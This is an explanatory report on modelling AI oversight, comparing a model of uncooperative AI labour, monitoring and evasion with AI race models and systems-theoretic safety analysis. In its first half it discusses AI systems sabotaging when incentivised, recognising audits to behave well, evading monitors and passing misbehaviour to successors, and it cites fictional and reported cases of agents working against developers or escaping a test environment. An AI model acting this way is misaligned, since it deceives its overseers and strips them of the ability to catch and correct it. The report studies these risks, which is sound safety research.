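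Uncooperative labour has two sources. One is leakage, in which people and cooperative AI systems produce it by accident, for example by designing a reward that turns out to favour cheating. The other is self-propagation, in which uncooperative labour produces more of itself. The model has no leakage in the other direction, because mistakes are unlikely to make a system more cooperative.

The model represents oversight with three accumulated quantities, or stocks. The first is faults that developers have documented but not yet fixed, and the second is faults they have fixed. The third, evasion, covers everything that keeps misbehaviour out of sight. People and cooperative AI systems add to the documented stock, and documented faults move into the fixed stock at a constant rate. Evasion grows because uncooperative labour adds to it and because larger, more automated systems are harder to observe,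 even if nothing in them is trying to hide.

The observed fraction is the sum of the documented and fixed stocks divided by the total of all three stocks. The fixed fraction is the fixed stock divided by the same total. Only the fixed fraction limits uncooperative labour, because a fault that developers know about but haven't fixed continues to spread.

EleutherAI measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years. One unit of time, written σ, passes whenever AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.72, so a doubling takes 0.69 units. The model assumes that anything that speeds up AI development speeds up both pools and all three stocks equally, so the speed cancels out of the equations for the shares. Fast and slow booms then pass through the same states, so using the model doesn't require forecasting how fast the boom will be.

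### One step of the equation

Let *q* be the uncooperative share of AI labour and *h* the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. If leakage, *k*, is the same for people and cooperative AI systems, as EleutherAI assumes in its central case, the share changes according to

d*q*/dσ = *γ*(*U*/*T* − *q*)

*U* = (1 − *f*)*G*

*G* = *k*(1 − *q* + *h*) + *r* *q*

*T* = 1 − *q* + *h* + *r* *q* − *δ* *f* *G*

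*G* is the new uncooperative labour before any correction. Its first term is leakage and its second is self-propagation, where *r* compares how well uncooperative and cooperative labour reproduce themselves. Fixes intercept a fraction *f* of *G*, leaving *U*. Some fixes, such as a filter that blocks an output, destroy the work they intercept, while others, such as retraining, turn it into cooperative work. The fraction destroyed is *δ*, so total new production, *T*, is slightly less than the sum of the inputs. The uncooperative share of labour, *q*, moves towards the uncooperative share of new production, *U*/*T*, at a speed set by the turnover rate *γ*.

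EleutherAI's central values are *q* = 0.05, *h* = 5, *k* = 0.062, *r* = 1, *f* = 0.28, *δ* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1.75. With these,

*G* = 0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05 = 0.419

*U* = 0.72 × 0.419 = 0.302

*T* = 6 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.419 = 5.918

so *U*/*T* is 0.0510, and the share grows at a rate of 1.75 × (0.0510 − 0.05), or about 0.002 per unit of σ. It is almost steady. Now set human labour to zero and leave everything else alone. *G* falls to 0.109, *U* to 0.078 and *T* to 0.979. Uncooperative labour makes up 8.0% of new production, and the rate jumps to about 0.05.

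| | Human labour 5 times AI labour | No human labour |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage, relative to all labour | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Self-propagation, relative to all labour | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| Uncooperative share of new production, after fixes | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Change in the uncooperative share per unit of σ | +0.2 points | +5.3 points |

Leakage hardly changes, because AI systems make mistakes at the same rate as the people they replace, but self-propagation matters six times as much, because human labour no longer dilutes it. EleutherAI therefore predicts that the trend in misbehaviour will bend upwards as AI takes over more of the work, unless developers put more effort into oversight. The bend depends heavily on setting *r* to 1. If uncooperative labour couldn't reproduce itself at all, leakage alone would keep the share at about 5% or less.

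The share initially rises by five points per unit, then levels off. If the fixed fraction stayed at 0.28, the share would settle at about 16%. In the full model it settles at about 25%, because a larger uncooperative pool produces more evasion and the fixed fraction drops to about 0.19. By then, monitoring would catch about a third of misbehaviour, so developers would observe a rate of about 8% when the true rate was 25%.

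### Where the numbers come from

Calibration is what separates this model from most of the others so far, but the quality of the evidence varies a great deal.

| Quantity | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed misbehaviour | 2.5% | Deception in ChatGPT traffic, and sabotage in simulated tests of Gemini |
| Observed fraction | 50% | Experiments with monitors, which caught roughly 30–90%, and detection rates in cybersecurity |
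| True uncooperative share | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Fix rate | 1.27 | How fast known faults declined in five Anthropic system cards |
| Human labour relative to AI labour | 5 | A guess that AI speeds up developers by 20% |
| Leakage | 0.062 | Chosen to keep today's share roughly steady |
| Self-propagation | 1 | An assumption of equality |
| Strength of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Judgement |
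| Destroyed fraction | 0.7 | Judgement about the mix of current safeguards |

The observed rate has the most data behind it, but the data measure something else. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, compared with 7.7% for the previous version, GPT-5.1. Deception here includes invented citations and answers that sounded more confident than the model's reasoning, and nothing suggests that such faults reproduce themselves in later models. If the observed fraction is 50%, the GPT-5.1 rate would imply a true share of about 15%, which is above the level that EleutherAI regards as high-risk.

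The simulated tests are closer to the work of building AI. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) placed Gemini models in 17 scenarios that gave them a reason to sabotage something, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The rate usually fell almost to zero when the researchers made the scenarios more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about the same research, describes a scenario where a model summarised a spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. Deleting a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. In the discussion, one of the researchers warned against averaging complicated behaviour into a few numbers. EleutherAI's model depends on such an average, and it is hard to see how a model of this type could do without one.

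To estimate the fix rate, EleutherAI tracked scores on one version of an audit across successive models. The part of the score above the minimum halved about every four months. Dividing the estimated five-month doubling time for AI labour by this half-life gives roughly the central value of 1.27. When documenting and fixing are in balance, developers have fixed 1.27/2.27, or 56%, of the faults they know about. Since they know of half of all faults, the fixed fraction is 28%.

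If models are getting better at recognising audits, falling scores don't show that developers are fixing faults. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of one of the five cards, argues that the card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It adds that the card's evaluators may agree because they share assumptions, since most come from the same model family. In research by Anthropic, a language model that had to pick the real transcript from a pair chose the simulated one only 4.6% of the time in tests of cheating on programming tasks. Giving the auditor real codebases and tools raised this to 32.8%, still short of the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. A model that sees only one transcript has a harder job, so these figures probably overstate how often models recognise a test.

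The fix rate also weakens the claim that the speed of AI development doesn't matter. Suppose the half-life of a known fault is four months whatever the pace of development, perhaps because people have to approve each fix. If AI labour doubled every three months instead of every five, the fix rate would drop to 0.75. With the other values unchanged, the plateau disappears and the uncooperative share eventually approaches 100%. The path is independent of speed only if oversight accelerates along with everything else, and whether it will is a large part of what people disagree about.

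EleutherAI estimated leakage indirectly, by assuming that today's share is in balance and solving the equation for *k*, so errors in the other estimates carry over. One of these estimates is the ratio of human to AI labour. Developers report speed-ups larger than 20%, but EleutherAI discounted these because other research found that developers overestimate the benefit. The size of the discount is a guess, and the starting ratio may already be out of date. The programmer Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic produces 80% of its code with its own coding agent, though this doesn't mean the agent does 80% of the work, since people still decide what to build. If AI labour already equalled human labour, the same calculation would give a leakage of about 0.045, and the share would settle near 15% instead of 25%. Self-propagation would then account for more of today's misbehaviour, and leakage for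 less.

Of the parameters that matter, self-propagation has the weakest evidence. EleutherAI sets it to 1, arguing that new training pipelines inherit most of their features from old ones, good and bad alike, and that cooperative systems could copy any successful strategy uncooperative ones discover. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects uncooperative systems to spread better. According to the equations, raising *r* from 1 to only 1.04 removes the plateau, although the share would then take an extremely long time to reach 100%.

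The destroyed fraction has no direct measurement behind it either, but varying it from 0 to 1 made little difference to EleutherAI's results.

### A plateau above the danger line

EleutherAI treats any path on which the uncooperative share exceeds 10% as high-risk, though it acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The model works best while cooperative labour is far larger than uncooperative labour, so a plateau of 25% mainly means the share has left the range where the model is informative.

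The share would also take a long time to reach that level. On the central path, AI labour overtakes human labour after about a year, a point EleutherAI calls parity. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is ten times human labour. It passes 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, more than five years after parity. The share rises faster under other plausible settings. When EleutherAI drew seven parameters at random from wide ranges, half of the paths that ended above 20% had crossed 20% by the time AI labour was ten times human labour, and a quarter had crossed it within about five months of parity.

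Nothing special happens at parity in the model. This counts against the idea that people will hand AI development over to AI at one decisive moment and only have to make sure the systems are trustworthy then. Changing the starting share or human leakage does not affect the final level, because human labour becomes negligible and paths from different starting points converge. The plateau is an attractor in the sense used earlier. A good start gives people more time, but oversight has to keep working afterwards.

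Several single changes would bring the plateau below 10%:

| What changes | Size of the change needed |
|---|---|
| Leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Self-propagation | About 30% lower |
| Monitoring | About 3 times as productive |
| Fix rate | About 6 times as high |

The first two depend mainly on how difficult alignment turns out to be, so developers can't simply choose them, but they can invest in the other two. Monitoring is the better investment in this model because developers can fix only what they have found. Even an extremely high fix rate would leave the share at about 8%.

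EleutherAI concludes that companies should invest roughly three times as much in safety as they do now. This conclusion follows from the central values and is only as reliable as those values. It also assumes that monitoring grows in proportion to investment. If monitoring grew with the square root of investment, as it might when the easiest research is done first, tripling it would require nine times the investment.

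### What a rising or falling rate would reveal

Developers can't see the true share, but they can track the misbehaviour their monitoring catches. EleutherAI used 900 random draws of the parameters to test how well this observed misbehaviour distinguishes good paths, where the true share stays below 10% in the long run, from bad ones. About 35% of all paths were good. When AI labour equalled human labour, 60% of the paths with observed misbehaviour at or below today's 2.5% were good, compared with 29% of those above it. When AI labour was five times human labour, the figures were 79% and 22%.

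The signal would be less useful in practice than these percentages suggest. For them to average 35%, only about a fifth of paths can have observed misbehaviour at or below today's level at parity. An alarm set to go off above that level would therefore go off on about 88% of bad paths, but also on about 67% of good ones. Waiting until AI labour was five times human labour would reduce false alarms to about half of good paths, but some bad paths would be well advanced by then.

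A low observed rate is never proof of safety, because for every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. A high observed rate is more conclusive, because the true rate is at least as high if the monitoring makes no false accusations. By parity, a third of the sampled paths had an observed rate that differed from every good path's by more than one percentage point.

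The 35% is the share of parameter combinations, within ranges that EleutherAI chose, that lead to a low plateau. It isn't the probability that things will go well. Someone who expected lower leakage would choose a different range and get a different percentage.

### AI 2027 in the same terms

AI 2027, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes a fictional company whose AI systems do more and more of its research. One system, Agent-3, doesn't work against its developers, but its successor, Agent-4, does and plans to make the next system loyal to itself. EleutherAI expressed this story in the quantities of its own model, setting leakage at 0.9 from the arrival of Agent-4. In this version, uncooperative labour makes up about 25% of the total when AI labour is ten times human labour, and nearly all of it when AI labour is a hundred times human labour.

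A change this sudden is visible in the observed rate of misbehaviour. Suppose monitoring catches only 10% of misbehaviour and the uncooperative share jumps from 10% to 50%. The observed rate rises from 1% to 5% and stays high until the new systems have had time to produce more evasion, which appears as a hump on a graph. EleutherAI also constructed a path that reaches the same end without a hump. In that path, leakage is constant at about 0.47, about 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative today, and monitoring catches only 7% of the misbehaviour. EleutherAI doesn't consider this plausible, since its lowest estimate for the fraction caught is 30%. But the example shows that the reassuring result, that failures usually give a warning, depends on monitoring being reasonably good at the start.

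In the version of AI 2027 that ends well, the company returns to an AI design whose reasoning people can read, slows its progress and moves most of its computing power to safety research, which then produces a breakthrough. The model cannot represent a breakthrough, so EleutherAI could calculate only what would hold the share steady until then. It found that making monitoring and fixing 30 times as productive would keep the share just above 10%. EleutherAI estimates that the company slows down tenfold and does ten times as much safety work. If the output of safety research grows with the square root of the effort, these changes together provide 10 × 3.2, or about 32 times as much oversight for each unit of growth in AI labour.

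EleutherAI calls this agreement surprising, but it probably deserves little weight. The story doesn't specify leakage, and EleutherAI notes that choosing 0.8 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 would have changed the result sharply. The calculation also implies, awkwardly, that with leakage at 0.9, fixes have to intercept almost everything AI systems produce. If 70% of the intercepted work is lost, as in the central case, the company loses about 60% of its gross output to stay near the line.

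### One prediction that came out right

The model implies that a newer audit should find more misbehaviour in an old AI system, because monitoring has improved while the system has stayed the same. EleutherAI checked this against Anthropic's system cards, which report scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool. In Petri, one AI system invents a situation and plays the user, and another grades the tested model's behaviour from 1 to 10. EleutherAI found that individual models' scores for misaligned behaviour tended to get worse from one card to the next.

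An old model's score could also worsen for other reasons. Anthropic released Petri with 111 scenarios, calling the evaluation "very provisional", and added 70 more in version 2.0, covering situations such as collusion between AI systems and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. Anthropic later combined Petri with a second tool that examines chosen behaviours in more depth. An old model may score worse because it now faces situations that are harder to handle well, even if earlier audits caught everything it did wrong in the situations they tested. The grader also changed with each card, and a grader that was stricter or raised more false alarms would worsen the scores without finding anything new.

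Some of the changes support EleutherAI's reading. If a model behaved well in an old audit because it recognised the test, and badly in a more realistic one, then monitoring has improved. But the published scores don't separate this from the other causes. The prediction was also easy to make, since auditors revise their tools to find more, and unchanged scores would have been more surprising.

EleutherAI expects that if auditors keep applying new methods to an old model, on a representative sample of the tasks people used it for at the time, the measured rate will rise and then level off. The level it reached would be an estimate of the true rate, and comparing it with the original audit would show what fraction that audit had caught. Companies would have to archive old models with their tools and working environments, and people would need to check a sample of the flagged cases to make sure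 the rise didn't come from false alarms. Even then, the rate might level off only because auditors had run out of ideas.

### Misbehaviour that doesn't reproduce

The assumption with the largest effect concerns the starting value of *q*. Labour counts as uncooperative if it misbehaves and passes that tendency on, but the data cover only misbehaviour. EleutherAI treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating, although it says this isn't true at present. It expects the assumption to become more accurate as AI systems gain more influence over their successors, and adopted it as a crude way to include that expectation in the model.

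If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the share ends at around 1.5% instead of 25%. This has a larger effect than any other single correction EleutherAI discusses, and it would remove the model's case for tripling investment in safety. Present evidence is closer to the lower figure. A chatbot that invents a citation doesn't make its successor invent citations unless the conversation ends up in training data. In 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, leading models couldn't yet copy themselves and survive without human help. But direct copying may not be the main route, since a model can also pass on traits through the training data it writes.

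Other simplifications hide risks. The model gives all uncooperative labour the same ability to reproduce, but real behaviours would differ. If half of the pool reproduced at a rate of 0.5 and the other half at 1.5, Fisher's theorem implies that selection would raise the average from 1 to 1.25 in one round, far above the 1.04 at which the plateau disappears. EleutherAI points out that the effect could be weaker in practice, because the copies a behaviour produces may not spread as well as the original. Tampering with a training set can alter thousands of a model's answers, for instance, without making that model tamper with anything. Selection would also act on cooperative labour and might strengthen it too.

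When EleutherAI let the rates of leakage and self-propagation vary strongly over time, the proportion of good paths also fell, from 35% to between 20% and 27%, depending on how extreme the fluctuations could be. A short period in which uncooperative systems spread easily can do permanent damage, whereas a short favourable period brings little lasting safety.

The model also leaves out people's reactions. Its spending on safety stays in proportion to AI development whatever the monitoring finds, although a company that saw misbehaviour rise from 2.5% to 8% would presumably respond. On the other hand, the model's fixes are never applied to cooperative work by mistake, so it understates the downsides of strict oversight. It also doesn't cover gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence even though AI systems do what their developers intend.

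Some critics will object to modelling AI oversight this way at all. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, which presents a similar type of model of AI development and international governance, concedes that combining many uncertain claims makes the end result "somewhat arbitrary". EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated guide to the model, defends the approach on the grounds that simple equations have worked for epidemics, the climate and the stability of banks. But researchers in those fields can check their models against past events, such as hundreds of disease outbreaks, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI workforce becoming uncooperative.

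In the guide, EleutherAI also answers the worry that deceptive systems would break the regularities the model relies on. It argues that deception distorts the measurements first, and that leakage and self-propagation are much harder for a deceiver to disturb. That may be true of the rates themselves, but EleutherAI infers leakage from observed misbehaviour, so if the observations are wrong, the estimate is too. It has no independent measurement of self-propagation. The audits that Treutlein and colleagues tested give limited reassurance. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones, but the sabotaging models hadn't learned to conceal what they were doing.

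EleutherAI considers the shift to misbehaviour that spreads without human help the most important thing to understand, and doubts that any single experiment could measure it. Simulations can give models strong incentives to find ways of reproducing their traits, but the settings are unrealistic. Tracing real failures back to their causes is more realistic, but it gives rough numbers and always lags behind the newest systems.

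## How much safety do competing developers choose? Race models

A company that tripled its investment in safety, as EleutherAI's model suggests, might fall behind competitors that didn't. Researchers use race models to study how much safety competing developers choose when precautions slow them down and finishing first is very valuable.

### Several teams and one prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

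A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds when *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows any capabilities, not even its own. If both choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. Now one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* × ε/μ. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/2. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

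*se*/μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1

With *n* teams the formula becomes μ/(*en*), because a team that rarely wins has less to lose from carelessness. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Now suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Overtaking is then worth less than *s* − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The other team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, which is lower when the lead is narrower.

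In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take more risks. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. If they know nothing, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know that their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the leader chooses 0.8, which is safer. But if the capabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the leader chooses 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. The average lead between two random capabilities is a third, so the average safety level falls from a half to a third.

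Adding teams can occasionally reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in this version of the model, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

### When haste pays and when it doesn't

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, replace the calculating teams with a population of developers who tend to copy whoever does well. This is the kind of selection the replicator equation describes, but in a finite population with random errors. Developers meet in pairs and race over multiple rounds for a prize. An unsafe developer works faster but loses everything with some probability.

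Suppose the race is short, so that the prize outweighs all other income, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Suppose also that the prize is worth 100 points for each round a safe developer needs to finish. Two safe developers tie and split the prize, so each gets 50 points per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in two thirds of the time and takes the whole prize, which comes to 150 points per round before allowing for the risk of a setback.

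| Chance of a setback | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

At 60%, haste gives a developer a higher payoff whatever the other does, so it spreads until everyone gets 30 instead of the 50 they would get if all developed safely. A rule that enforced safety would benefit all of them. At 20%, haste also spreads, but everyone then gets 60, so the same rule would make them worse off. At 90%, the outcome depends on the starting state, as with the two message formats in the first section. Safe development spreads once more than about 18% of developers develop safely.

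Han and colleagues derive two boundaries on the chance of a setback, given a speed advantage *s*. Above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here, developers do better if all of them are safe. Selection favours safety only above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78%. Between these values, the group would be better off safe but evolves towards unsafe development. With five developers in each race, the upper boundary rises to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

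In a long race, steady income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and developers may choose too much safety instead of too little. Developers who start safe and then copy their rival's last move do well. With the paper's main values and no monitoring, they prevail when the chance of a setback is between 25% and 50%, although everyone would earn more by rushing. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that range. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) notes that punishing all unsafe development can also reduce welfare in some short races.

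These warnings about regulation depend on whose welfare counts. In the model, welfare is the developers' average payoff, and a setback harms only the unsafe developer. Under those conditions, it may be reasonable to accept a 33% chance of failure in return for 50% more speed, as a start-up might with a new product. Han and colleagues also consider a version in which a setback hurts the safe competitor too, but the boundaries for short races don't move, because a developer who has lost the race has little payoff left to lose. Since neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race, the result is a poor argument against rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

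### Regulators, users and the press

A regulator is also a player with its own interests. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) studies a game between a user, a developer and a regulator. A developer earns 4 when users adopt its product, making the product safe costs 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe one is 1.5. If users adopt AI regardless, the developer should comply only if it expects a strict regulator more than a third of the time. But once developers comply, strict checks find no violations and the regulator saves money by relaxing them, which gives developers a reason to skip safety again.

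If users instead adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, a lenient regulator loses the 4 points it gets from adoption. Strict regulation, safe development and trust then form an equilibrium if strict checks lower the regulator's payoff by 0.5, but not if they lower it by 5, which is more than the regulator gains from adoption.

Buscemi and colleagues had language models play the users, developers and regulators, with GPT-4o in some runs and Mistral Large in others. In single-round games, making trust conditional led GPT-4o to trust and comply more. It had the opposite effect on Mistral Large, whose users refused the product and whose developers made it unsafe, even when regulation carried only a small payoff penalty. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators became less cooperative, while cooperation between Mistral Large's players fell at first and then recovered.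 The choice of language model affected the outcome so much that these runs can't be used to predict how real regulators would behave.

Users also need some way to learn who is trustworthy. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers or regulators at a cost. If a commentator accurately exposes an unsafe developer, users avoid its product, so developers can benefit from being safe even when the regulator is lenient. Under the model's payoffs, commentators investigate only if investigating costs less than the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess.

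### People and language models in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had about 340 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

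The researchers had expected a higher maximum risk to make people more careful. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In the fullest analysis, though, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment should test them.

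The evolutionary model did poorly as a forecast. At its standard settings, it predicts 98% unsafe choices when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han got a better fit by assuming that players only weakly imitate success and often change strategy at random. With those settings the model's behavior is mostly random, which is a reason not to read its sharp boundaries as predictions about companies.

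Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. People played in widely varying ways, while each model mostly kept to a few patterns.

A low rate doesn't show that a model has weighed the risks. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state correctly only 22% of the time. Calling the moves P and Q also changed its choices in some cases, depending on which letter stood for the safe move. These experiments are better evidence of how language models might behave if companies let them make such decisions than of how companies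 behave now.

### A shared risk that builds up over time

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster gives every team zero, yet this shared risk isn't enough to stop a race. But the teams choose a safety level only once, while real developers can see what others do and respond.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Each firm earns profits continuously rather than competing for a final prize, and its profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end all profits.

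For example, suppose that profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race, and that safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If they keep pace with safety research instead, profits grow by 5% a year without risk. Both firms are then better off holding back if racing carries a constant risk of more than 5% a year. Each may still be tempted to pull ahead, so restraint isn't guaranteed. Fudenberg and Koh show that, of these two patterns, only racing can be an equilibrium when the risk is low, either can be when it is intermediate, and only restraint can be when it is high. At intermediate risks, the outcome can depend on what the firms expect of each other.

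Information makes restraint easier to sustain here, the opposite of its effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because the models differ in whether teams can respond to each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* they choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close gives them a reason to cut corners. Here they can respond, so each needs to see that the other is still holding back. This seems closer to the situation of companies that release new models several times a year, so the older result is weak support for secrecy.

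Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms human experts in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

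Gan then asks why companies would race so fast when a catastrophe would destroy them too. Because companies are impatient, a month's delay lowers a company's expected payoff by 0.25%. Each company also counts only a third of the reduction in risk, because there are three of them. Without a contest for the market, a company should therefore accept another month's delay if it reduces the total hazard by more than 0.75 percentage points. At racing speed, a month's delay reduces the hazard by 8.3 points. Gan attributes the gap between these two figures to the prize for coming first.

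This explanation partly follows from how Gan set up the calculation. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition produces that speed. The model is more useful for comparing policies. For example, if only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so much of the benefit of a common rule is lost.

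### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, AI company employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which allows a rough check on race models. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which race models also assume. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), so many people inside the companies share this assumption, but the letter doesn't show how strong the pressure is.

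On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Race models predict this agreement. In the 60% row of the table above, every developer prefers a world where all are safe (50 points) to one where all rush (30), but still rushes if nothing binds the others. A developer can therefore consistently support a common slowdown in public and keep racing until one is in force.

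Companies' actions are better evidence. Fortune reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a secure test environment. This shows that a company will sometimes slow down without an agreement. It is consistent with *Racing to the Precipice*, where competing teams usually take some precautions, but it counts against the simplest picture of a race, in which nobody ever stops.

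An agreement also faces legal obstacles that none of these models includes. On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that an agreement to slow down would reduce the value of their subscriptions. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. Such an agreement is the one step that would get developers out of the dilemma. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while Altman said that companies needn't wait for one.

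On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so in that model it wouldn't slow the race, although the audits could still lower the risk.

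A race for one prize is a poor description of how these companies interact, because they earn money throughout, watch one another, negotiate in public and ask governments to change the rules. Fudenberg and Koh's model captures more of this. The older model would become more realistic if the first company to automate AI research gained a lead that nobody could close, since that lead would be something like a single prize.

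The strongest defence of race models is that public bargaining changes the game only if it produces verifiable, enforceable commitments. So far the companies have a voluntary accord and a lawsuit. Agreements between countries would be even harder, because no court could enforce them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That attitude corresponds to high enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. The 2026 paper also predicts that such a race would encourage secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

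## Where can control fail in a whole organisation or society? Systems-theoretic analysis

Race models treat each developer as a single player that picks a level of safety. A real developer consists of teams, committees and software that send one another instructions and reports, and the White House accord depends on these internal controls working. Systems-theoretic analysis is a method for finding ways these controls could fail.

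### Accidents in which no part fails

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because its software switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but unfolding the legs also set them off. The legs, sensors and software all worked as designed. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements.

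Older methods of safety analysis divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone, and if no feedback loops connect them. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* proposes a different model of accidents, called STAMP, which treats safety as a control problem. Each controller decides what to do using a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) attributes a lander's crash to an error in the computer's process model, which showed the spacecraft on the ground while it was still in the air. The computer therefore sent a normal command at the wrong moment.

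### A release decision, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) turns this model into a four-step procedure. For example, a developer could use STPA to examine its own process for deciding whether to release a new AI model.

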